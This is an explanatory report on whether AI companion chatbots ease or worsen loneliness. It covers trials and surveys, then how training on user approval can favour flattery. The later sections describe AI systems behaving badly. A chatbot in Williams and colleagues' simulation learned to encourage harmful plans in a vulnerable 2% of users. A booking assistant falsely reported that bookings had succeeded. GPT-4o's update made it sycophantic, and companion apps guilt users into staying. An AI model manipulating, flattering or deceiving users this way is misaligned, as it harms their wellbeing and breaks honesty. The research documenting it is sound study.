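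To test the claim, researchers would have to assign some people to use a chatbot for emotional support over many months and others to go without, then compare how the two groups handled real quarrels. The results would also depend on how the chatbot behaved. One that flatters people may make them less willing to repair a quarrel, while one that asks how the other person saw things might make them more willing.

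There is better evidence for using AI to rehearse difficult conversations. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Difficult Conversations* (Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, 2026) starts from the observation that these conversations are important to healthy relationships but people are reluctant to begin them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's description of the experiment, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have, then half used AI to prepare for it and half used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

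The researchers found no sign in participants' ratings of their real conversations that practicing with an agreeable chatbot had set them up for disappointment when the other person was less accommodating, even when the conversations went differently from the rehearsal. Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, thinks practice helps mainly with working out how to begin. A nurse, for example, may know what is wrong with the staffing on her ward but not how to start the conversation with her manager.

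The result doesn't rule out lost practice, because it concerns a single conversation that people already knew they needed to have. It also depended on people using the AI to prepare. Left to herself, the nurse might spend the same twenty minutes complaining about her manager, feel better, and put off the conversation for another month. Because the comparison group did something unrelated, the experiment can't show whether a chatbot helps more than a friend, or whether people who rehearse with a chatbot miss out on the friend's company.

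Some teenagers use AI companions to practise social interactions, apparently on their own initiative. In the 2025 survey, 18% used them this way, compared with 12% who used them for emotional or mental health support.

### Whether comfort removes the push to seek company

Guingrich and Graziano's trial bears on whether comfort from a chatbot makes people less inclined to seek company. They assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing online word games such as Wordle. They analysed data from the 155 who completed the study.

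The comparison group played word games, so both groups spent about the same time typing alone, and any difference between them would have to come from something other than lost time. The researchers found no significant differences in loneliness, perceived effects on relationships, or scores on a social health scale that covers friendships, family ties and a sense of belonging.

The groups did differ on one measure, the desire to connect. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who chatted with Replika reported an average of 1.95 on day 7 and 1.94 on day 14, compared with 1.46 and 1.49 for people who played word games. If comfort from a chatbot removed the push to seek company, the Replika group should have reported less desire to connect than the other group. The difference had disappeared by day 21.

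Guingrich and Graziano interpret the higher scores as a greater wish to connect with other people, but their questions didn't mention other people. Participants rated statements such as "I want or need company right now", and someone who wanted to chat with Replika again could have agreed. The higher scores could also mean that the conversations left people wanting something they hadn't got. Either way, Replika had not reduced people's desire for company, at least among participants who were paid to use it briefly.

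The trial was also too small to rule out modest effects on relationships, and ten minutes a day is far less than the hours that devoted users spend. Few participants became devoted users; of those who answered a survey four weeks later, 22% had kept using Replika after the trial, compared with 62% who had kept playing the word games.

People's impressions of how a chatbot affects their relationships may be unreliable. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to believe it had helped their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends, but their scores on the social health scale were not significantly related to how humanlike they found it. They may have noticed benefits too small for the scale to detect, or people who like a chatbot may rate it generously.

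Another experiment suggests that comfort from a chatbot and connection to other people can increase together. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness-oriented AI companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without one. If comfort had removed their interest in other people, we would expect them to feel less connected. However, a companion designed for wellbeing may have encouraged them to take part in campus life, which a general assistant might not do.

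That paper also proposes that chatbots could displace human ties by leading users to care for them. Some companion apps express loneliness or distress when users try to leave, and users may respond by looking after the app at the expense of people who need them. For example, a widower might visit his neighbour less because he feels responsible for a chatbot that seems to miss him. The idea is untested, but it would explain why someone could see less of other people even if the chatbot did little to relieve their loneliness.

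### What a chatbot would have to replace

In the UBC trial with 296 first-semester students, only those who texted another student were less lonely after two weeks. Texting the supportive chatbot Sam did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. This suggests that people who replace human contact with a chatbot could lose some relief from loneliness.

But Sam did no worse than the journal. In the university's news release, the researchers caution that the study doesn't show that chatbots are harmful or make people lonelier. Adding a chatbot to a student's day made no measurable difference to loneliness, but a student who chatted with Sam instead of texting a classmate would have missed the benefit the classmate provided.

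It is harder to judge how much of that benefit comes from texting alone. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the paired students had met briefly in the laboratory before they began. Both groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day, so the students with human partners weren't simply talking more. A third of the students with human partners swapped contact details at the end. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group, which Sam could not do. Some of the benefit may therefore come from gaining an acquaintance on campus, and that part would be smaller with a stranger in another country.

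The trial may also have understated what a chatbot can do. Most of the students were only mildly lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement, and it isn't clear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Both are reasons for caution about the size of the gap, but the main finding is more secure than many in this field because the researchers registered their plan in advance (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*).

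Dunn, the study's senior author, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if someone is starving and has nothing else but shouldn't replace meals. The nurse loses little by choosing the chatbot at eight in the morning, when the alternative is roughly the journal, but she could lose more at six in the evening, when she could talk to her partner instead.

### A year of loneliness and chatbot use

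Trials lasting two to four weeks can't show what happens to people's relationships over a year. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year, four months apart. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four.

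Participants in each survey said how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as getting advice on life decisions, having regular conversations or seeking companionship. They also said how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use each time, and its average frequency hardly changed over the year.

Repeated surveys let researchers test whether loneliness predicts a later change in chatbot use, and whether chatbot use predicts a later change in loneliness. If loneliness leads people to chatbots, those who feel more isolated in January should be using chatbots more in May. If chatbots make people lonelier, those who use them more in January should feel more isolated in May. A single survey would show only that loneliness and chatbot use are correlated.

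The researchers found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated four months after that. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected again turned to chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

Dunn thinks the measures gave different results because one changes more easily than the other. A few bad months can change whether someone has felt isolated lately. Their general sense of having people in their life is more like part of their self-image, and a few extra conversations with a chatbot are unlikely to change it. If this explanation is right, chatbot use does make people lonelier, but the effect is too small to show up in the more stable measure within four months.

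The disagreement could also mean that the effect is doubtful. Emotional isolation was measured with a single question, and answers to single questions tend to fluctuate. The researchers also urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they had not committed in advance to one deciding test. If chatbot users had been steadily losing friends, one would eventually expect the broader measure to fall as well, but it did not fall detectably within the year.

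Even the result for emotional isolation doesn't establish a cause. The surveys covered major life events, including breakups, relocations and new relationships, and none was followed by an increase in chatbot use, which makes a few rival explanations less likely. But the surveys would not have recorded a slow estrangement from a sister, which could lead someone to use a chatbot more in spring and feel more isolated by autumn. 404 Media reports that Folk, for similar reasons, cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral, although he thinks it suggests a feedback loop.

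Folk guesses that people sometimes talk to AI when they could have had a more rewarding conversation with a person. The year-long study can't test this because it didn't follow individual conversations. Asking people to give up AI altogether can't isolate the effect either, since they would also lose its help with tasks like spreadsheets. Researchers could instead recruit people who already use chatbots for emotional support and randomly ask half of them to stop only that use. Everyone would keep a diary of whom they told about each bad day. If a nurse had a hard day with a patient, for example, her diary would show whether she told her partner that evening, told a friend at the weekend, or told nobody.

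## Why the same support affects people differently

Suppose the nurse has a colleague on the ward who moved to the city last month, lives alone and knows nobody there outside work. Both write to the same chatbot after the same bad night, and both calm down. In the evening, the nurse tells her partner what happened, but her colleague has nobody to tell and opens the chatbot again. After a year of this, the chatbot might have helped one of them and harmed the other, and a study that reported only the average change could miss both effects.

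### How an average can hide opposite effects

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot lowers loneliness by 2 points on a 100-point scale among people with close ties and raises it by 6 points among isolated people. Three research teams each test it on 100 people but recruit different proportions of the two groups.

| People with close ties | Isolated people | Average change in loneliness |
|---|---|---|
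| 90 | 10 | −1.2 |
| 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | +2 |

The first team reports a benefit, the second no effect and the third harm, although the chatbot affects each kind of person the same way in all three trials. The results differ because each trial has a different mix of people. In the second trial, three people gain a little for every one who loses a lot, so the gains and losses cancel out on average.

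An average of zero can also mean that the chatbot did nothing for anyone. To find out, researchers have to record people's ties before the trial and compare the groups afterwards. That takes roughly four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size. Researchers who try many groupings will also find some differences by chance, so it helps to have a theory that predicts who should benefit.

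### Two predictions about who benefits

According to the compensation hypothesis, chatbots help most where human support is scarce. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* (Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius, 2026) derives a version of it from resource substitution theory, which holds that people gain more from a resource when they have fewer alternatives to it. By this reasoning, a chatbot would help the nurse, who has other people to talk to, less than her colleague, who may have no one else.

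Campos-Castillo and colleagues cite adolescents in the remote Arctic who appreciated a chatbot "built like a friend". They also cite a survey of young people from sexual and gender minorities, in which transgender and nonbinary respondents were more likely than the others to have talked to a chatbot as a friend for several days or longer. These examples concern who uses chatbots, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such users benefit more.

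The rival hypothesis is that the rich get richer, meaning that people with strong social ties benefit more from AI companions than isolated people do. Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue for it in a September 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* article on AI companions and social inequality. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they argue that people with strong ties use a companion to rehearse a difficult conversation or to cope until a friend is free, while isolated people use it in place of human company and may lose social skills for lack of practice. The journal article offers a framework for existing evidence and reports no new experiment.

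In a 2002 study of early internet use, the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues found that using the internet predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. The problem may be worse with chatbots, since a lonely person in a 1990s chat room was at least talking to other people.

Both hypotheses predict that people who lack company will turn to chatbots more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* found this pattern over twelve months, but the finding can't show which hypothesis is right because both predict it. The hypotheses differ on whether isolated people then gain more or less than well-connected people.

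Both could be partly right. Campos-Castillo and colleagues also draw on power-dependence theory, which holds that people depend more on a source of support when they have fewer alternatives. The nurse's colleague might therefore get more relief from the chatbot than the nurse does and find it harder to give up. A study would support compensation if it measured only the colleague's mood, but suggest the opposite if it measured only her dependence.

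### Companionship and wellbeing on Character.AI

The most detailed evidence on these differences comes from Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, including friends, mentors and romantic partners. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the service for more than a month. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages. The study later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

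Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots. But 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship.

The researchers measured wellbeing with six questions, on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. They measured intensity of use with questions about time spent, the number of chatbots used, emotional connection to them and their place in daily life. People who used chatbots more intensely reported higher wellbeing (a coefficient of 0.27). People who used them mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than others with the same intensity of use (−0.48). This negative link also held when the researchers identified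 companionship use from people's descriptions or from their chats.

How intensity and openness related to wellbeing also depended on purpose. The figures below, calculated by adding the study's coefficients, show the difference in wellbeing associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in either.

| | Companionship as main purpose | Other main purposes |
|---|---|---|
| More intense use | −0.01 | +0.30 |
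| More willingness to disclose personal matters | −0.30 | +0.08 |

Among people who mainly wanted companionship, heavy users were about as well off as light users, while among people with other purposes, heavy users were better off. The relationship with wellbeing reversed more clearly for disclosure, as companionship users who told the chatbots more about themselves reported lower wellbeing. Conversation topics may explain some of this. Of the most personal conversations, 60.8% concerned emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts, which people with high wellbeing rarely have to disclose.

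These two patterns are less certain than the overall link with companionship. They appeared only when the researchers measured companionship by people's stated main purpose, so they depend on about 130 companionship users. Neither was significant with the other measures of companionship the researchers could test.

### What one survey leaves open

People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, and more willing to disclose personal matters to it. If chatbots made up for missing human support, the link between companionship use and low wellbeing should have been weaker in this group. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in this link by network size, and their further tests favoured the conclusion that any difference was negligible. But the estimate was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.28, which is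 consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

The link between overall intensity of use and wellbeing did depend on network size. In a model that included network size, the coefficients imply that one more standard deviation of intensity went with 0.36 more wellbeing among people with small networks and 0.14 more among people with large ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use went with poor wellbeing among people with small networks, but the paper's coefficients imply the opposite.

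Zhang and colleagues interpret this result as a sign of substitution, in which heavy chatbot use weakens the benefit people get from their friends. The result fits compensation equally well, because it also means that among people with few friends, heavy users were better off than light users. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it was cross-sectional, meaning that each person answered only once.

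Similarly, the negative link with companionship may arise because people who are already unhappy look for a companion. The survey also covered only current users, so it missed people who had left because the chatbot made them miserable or because they had made friends.

Zhang and colleagues also followed people for a year, which gives limited evidence about whether companionship use precedes changes in wellbeing. After accounting for initial wellbeing and later use, they found no significant direct link between companionship use at the start and wellbeing a year later, but they did find a very small indirect link through continued use (−0.02). Of the 439 people who returned for the follow-up, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. People who had used the chatbots more intensely were more likely to continue, but companionship use at the start didn't predict who would stop.

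### When human support is already there

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) came closer to testing the two hypotheses. It surveyed 1,200 Chinese students at four colleges three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart. The students rated statements such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for" and reported their loneliness and social anxiety. At the start, they also rated the support they had from family, friends and others close to them.

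Students who felt more supported by AI at the second survey tended to be less lonely at the third, but only if they also had strong human support. The slope of loneliness on AI support was −0.287 for students one standard deviation above average in human support and −0.023, too small to distinguish from zero, for those one standard deviation below. This matches the rich-get-richer hypothesis in that the students who benefited already had strong human support, but Hu found no sign that AI support made poorly supported students lonelier.

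Students who felt more supported by AI tended to become more socially anxious by the next survey, especially if they had little human support. Hu suggests these students may have had less practice talking to people, or that anxious students may find a chatbot easier to talk to.

There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on these results:

- AI support didn't significantly predict loneliness between the first and second surveys.
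- The scale counted practical and informational help, so a student could score highly because a chatbot explained her coursework well.
- Hu recruited whole classes but couldn't identify them in the data, which probably made the results look more certain than they were.
- The average depression score barely changed between the last two surveys (12.39 and 12.45), yet the reported share above the screening threshold jumped from 55% to 73%. These figures are hard to reconcile.

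*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports the reverse pattern in a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for companionship. Users were less lonely than non-users, and the gap was wider among people with few contacts (1.61 points at the lower quartile of social connectedness, compared with 0.67 at the upper quartile). Among users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier.

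Age may explain part of the contrast with the students. A first-year student with no friends is surrounded by people who might become friends, so an evening with a chatbot could take time she might have spent getting to know them. An eighty-year-old who can't manage the stairs and has outlived his friends has less company for a chatbot to replace. Elizabeth Dunn made a similar point about the trial in which texting a fellow student worked better than texting a chatbot. According to UBC Psychology, she said that university students have many chances to socialise and that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people.

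But the Guangzhou survey was cross-sectional and did not use a random sample. Older people who are comfortable with new technology may be more outgoing or healthier than those who are not, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this.

### Users with the fewest alternatives

Two studies of very lonely students offer some support for compensation. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes the first, which involved Chinese students with severe loneliness. Those who talked to Replika became less lonely than those who relied on standard psychological support activities, with benefits after one, three and five months. They also became less socially anxious, contrary to what Hu's results suggest. These students used Replika as part of an organised intervention, whereas Hu's students used AI however they liked.

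In the second study, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month. According to SmarterArticles, 90% of the students were lonely, and 30 students (3%) said without being asked that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Others may have had the same experience and not mentioned it.

Without a comparison group, we can't know how many of the thirty would have recovered anyway or found help elsewhere. The survey also left out people who stopped using Replika within a month, including any it hadn't helped in a crisis. These accounts still deserve weight because a person who came through a suicidal crisis would count as just one respondent among a thousand in an average wellbeing score, although that benefit matters far more than a slightly better mood for everyone else.

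There is less evidence for other groups who may struggle to find human support. Hu cites research on autistic users that treats chatbots as an accessible way to ease loneliness. Chatbots may help people who find ordinary conversation exhausting, but to establish this, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who had no chatbot.

### Replika users' posts before and after

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit posts to compare 1,984 Replika users with users of other chatbots (such as ChatGPT), users of voice assistants, and people who had posted about neither. The study followed the Replika users for a year before and a year after each one's first post or comment in a Replika forum. Software matched people with similar posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress.

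The researchers then compared how much each group changed. For example, if lonely posts rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% in a comparison group, the estimated effect would be 0.6 percentage points. Comparing changes prevents stable differences between the groups, such as Replika users having always been lonelier, from skewing the estimate.

Replika users' posts came to show more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of any comparison group. The increase was 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points larger than in those groups for loneliness, and 0.61 to 1.39 points larger for suicidal thoughts. The paper also reports large relative differences for loneliness, from 63% to 106%, but the increase amounts to about one extra lonely post in every 200.

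HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* calls the study one of the first long-term causal examinations of these effects. That seems too strong, because matching can't account for something that happens just as a person joins, and the researchers' interviewees often turned to AI companions during grief or a breakup. A divorce, for example, could lead someone both to join Replika and to write sadder posts.

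The timing and the forums also raise doubts. The researchers identified users from forum posts starting in January 2023, shortly before Replika switched off erotic roleplay, and some may have joined because of that change. They also collected each person's entire Reddit history, which would include posts in the Replika forums, where loneliness is a common topic.

Their interviews with 18 users of AI companions suggest that the effects can change over time for the same person, as well as differ between people. Early on, users described having a safe place to say things they could not say elsewhere, and some practised difficult conversations, such as one with a supervisor. Later, some came to see the companion as irreplaceable and feared losing it. A chatbot might help the nurse's colleague in her first month in the city but leave her worse off if it were still her only confidant two years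 later.

### What a developer can and cannot see

The people most affected may also be few. In their 2025 research on ChatGPT, OpenAI and MIT found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. If one user in a hundred scored 5 points higher on a loneliness scale and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 0.05 points. A company that tracked only the average would probably miss this, so it would have to look at these users separately.

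Hours of use would be a poor way to identify users in trouble. In a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that usage did not directly predict loneliness, but that small social networks, neuroticism and problematic use were among the factors that did. Using a chatbot for emotional reasons may be a better warning sign, but a developer who asked new users for their main purpose would miss many people who do so. On Character.AI, nearly half of those who named another purpose still described the relationship as some form of companionship.

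Developers can learn more from the content of conversations. The nurse might ask for help telling her partner about the night, then mention the next morning that the talk went well. Her colleague might ask the same question about the same patient for the fifth time, or write that she has nobody else to tell. If the chatbot has memory across conversations, its developer could detect both patterns. The developer could also notice when someone stops mentioning friends, although she may still be seeing them.

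But chat logs can't show whom the colleague would have called if the chatbot had not been there. If she stops writing, she may have made friends, moved to another company's chatbot, or become too depressed to type, and the log would look the same in each case.

The company would learn more by asking her whether she has anyone nearby to call than by guessing from her messages. Her answer would help a developer who wanted to protect her, but it would also identify her as a customer who would find it hard to leave.

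## Why training on user approval can favour comfort over lasting benefit

A chatbot company could learn that a user has nobody else to call and still train a chatbot that serves her badly, because the usual training method scores replies without accounting for what happens to her after she closes the app.

### How raters' choices become a chatbot's habits

Suppose a rater compares two replies to the nurse's message about the patient who died. Reply A assures her that she did everything she could. Reply B says the night sounds awful and asks whether a colleague who was there could go over it with her. From many thousands of such comparisons, the reward model learns to give each reply a score, *r*, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one reply to the other. In the standard version, the predicted share of raters who prefer A is

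1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores predict an even split. If 60% of raters prefer A, its score ends up about 0.4 higher than B's.

The developer next adjusts the chatbot to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *x* is a user's message and *y* is the chatbot's reply. The symbol π stands for the probability that the chatbot in training gives to each possible reply, and π₀ stands for the same probability in the model it started as. E means an average over many messages and replies, so the first term is the average score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and is zero if nothing has changed. β sets how heavily the developer penalises drift. Without this penalty, training tends to produce odd replies that the reward model overrates, because the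 reward model is least reliable for text unlike anything the raters saw.

Even with the penalty, training can turn raters' mild preference for a reply into a strong tendency to give it. In the chatbot that does best on this objective, each reply's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives only two replies, A and B, equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. With β at 1, the trained chatbot would give A 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, it would give A about 98% of the time, so the 40% of people who preferred B would hardly ever get it.

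The message *x* can include the whole conversation so far, but the score reflects only how good the reply looks at that moment, before the appeal of a warm tone has had time to fade.

### When a reply changes the person who judges it

The objective also assumes that people's standards stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They give the user a state, θ, which covers anything that affects her judgement, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The score becomes *r*(*x*, *y*, θ). Each reply can change θ, and therefore how she rates later replies.

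Suppose, for example, that the nurse would always rate balanced replies 6 out of 10. If the chatbot instead spent five conversations discouraging her from confiding in anyone else, she would rate those conversations 4, but she would then depend on the chatbot and rate every later conversation 8. Over ten conversations, both approaches would total 60 points. Over a hundred, the balanced approach would total 600 and the manipulative one 780.

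Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple case in which the user has two possible states and can't change back. If the changed user would give higher scores on average than the unchanged one ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by changing her. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent this kind of problem, because the system then ignores delayed harms as well as delayed gains. In their clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a click today but loses the site its readers' trust, and a system that considers only the next click will always choose that headline.

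If the nurse's standards change, a developer has to decide which version of her should judge the replies. Each choice rewards something different.

| Whose judgement counts | What training rewards | Example from Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self | Serving her original wishes, even if she has outgrown them | A therapy chatbot encourages Charlie's unhealthy thinking because he approved of it at the start |
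| The self at each moment | Moving her into a state in which she is easy to please | A recommender turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then rates conspiracy content highly |
| The final self | Any change she ends up approving of, however it came about | An assistant soothes Alice's worries about her health until she enjoys fast food without guilt |

If the chatbot is judged by the user's earlier preferences, it can't raise its score by altering her later ones. But her later preferences may be better informed. If the nurse's conversations have helped her realise that her partner belittles her work, her wish in June to confide in him less deserves more weight than her wish in January to tell him everything. Serving earlier preferences can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues imagine Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would hate the life. An assistant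 that served that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

They compare eight rules of this kind and find that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is so cautious that an AI following it would often do nothing.

In their view, ordinary preference training resembles letting the final self judge, because raters decide after reading a reply that may already have flattered or persuaded them. The training usually accounts only for short-term effects, so it neither rewards nor penalises the chatbot for making the nurse dependent by June. A longer feedback loop can still arise if the company keeps retraining on fresh ratings, because earlier versions of the chatbot will have influenced the raters, and many people who disliked it will have left.

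### Social reward hacking

Reward hacking is when an AI system earns its reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, such as a cleaning robot knocking over vases to have more to clean up. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, extend the idea to relationships. In social reward hacking, an AI uses social and relational cues to shape what users want or how they see things. This earns it short-term reward, such as good ratings, longer conversations or more personal disclosure, but harms users' long-term psychological wellbeing.

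Social reward hacking is hard to recognise from a transcript because the definition depends on what happens to the user later, not only on how well a reply scores. Telling the nurse that she did everything she could would qualify if it earned high ratings while months of such reassurance left her less able to judge her own work. The same reply wouldn't qualify if she slept better and still asked a colleague about the night.

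The definition of social reward hacking doesn't require anyone to intend the harm. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues suggest that it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. People can learn to guard against a romance fraudster, but an effect that builds up over hundreds of pleasant conversations is harder to notice.

### An early warning from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained to be safe, and mostly used copies of it to play the users. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and gave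 a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users respond this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. A developer looking only at average behaviour would have missed the problem, just as an average loneliness score can hide a few people who are doing badly.

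Adding safety examples did little to help, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In another setting, a booking assistant had learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. With the filter, it stopped lying and began talking users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the study can't show how many real people would do the same. But it shows how precisely a model can learn through training to exploit such people, if they exist. More direct evidence about flattery has since come from a case involving real users' ratings and from experiments with human participants.

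### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

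OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that its changes had weakened its primary reward signal. The reward *r* in the training objective had become a mixture that gave more weight to what users liked when they rated a response. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

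OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that testers had instructions to look at tone and style but none about sycophancy, though some still felt that the model was slightly "off". The company also ran A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Users' positive reactions persuaded it to go ahead, so user approval helped both to shape the model and to justify releasing it.

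*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, who considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all because he doesn't think researchers understand all the ways it can go wrong. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, OpenAI said that personal advice had not been a primary focus and that it had since recognised how many people used ChatGPT for this.

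This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes in the update. Still, the episode makes Williams and colleagues' main concern more credible, because feedback like the kind they simulated seems to have made a widely used product flatter its users more. GPT-4o's flattery was so widespread that users complained within days. If it had flattered only one user in fifty, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

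### Flattery after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how flattery from a chatbot affects what people want to do after a conflict. In the most realistic of its three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed half the chatbots to treat the person's actions as justified and the other half to treat them as unjustified.

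People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right in a quarrel on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A reward model trained on their ratings would favour the flattering chatbot, even though it made them less willing to make amends.

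In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. The flattering reply had about the same effect on their judgement whether it sounded warm or machine-like, and whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Making a chatbot sound colder or reminding people that it is an AI therefore probably wouldn't solve this problem. Flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

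The comparison may overstate the appeal of flattery. According to the team's 2025 preprint of the same title, the other chatbot was instructed to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would enjoy eight rounds of such criticism. The study had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. We therefore can't tell whether people would prefer flattery to a chatbot that sympathised with them and then asked how the other person saw things.

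It is also unclear whether being less willing to apologise was bad for everyone in the live experiment. The conflicts were ambiguous, so some participants may have been in the right, and someone who always apologises to a bullying partner might benefit from hearing that she needn't. The experiment measured participants' intentions just after the conversation, not whether their quarrels lasted longer.

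Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had, yet the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. Since the test had no posts where the forum backed the poster, some of these errors could reflect poor moral judgement rather than a bias toward the user. But the models also affirmed users' actions more often than people did on general requests for advice, which suggests that bias plays a part. The team ran these tests in 2025 on models that developers have since replaced, so the percentages may not hold for current chatbots.

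### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Time spent in conversation, like user ratings, is a proxy for benefit. A company trying to increase that time has most to gain when a user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how six companion apps respond at that moment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye after four exchanges, in 200 conversations with each app. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply tried to manipulate the user into staying.

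The rate of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included appealing to guilt, hinting at something still to come, and roleplaying physically holding the user back.

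To test whether such tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot called Jessie for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied in one of six ways, and people could then leave or continue. The table shows the averages.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further time (seconds) | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A kind farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
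| A grab at the user's arm and a refusal to let go | 63 | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving without answering | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea not to leave because it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

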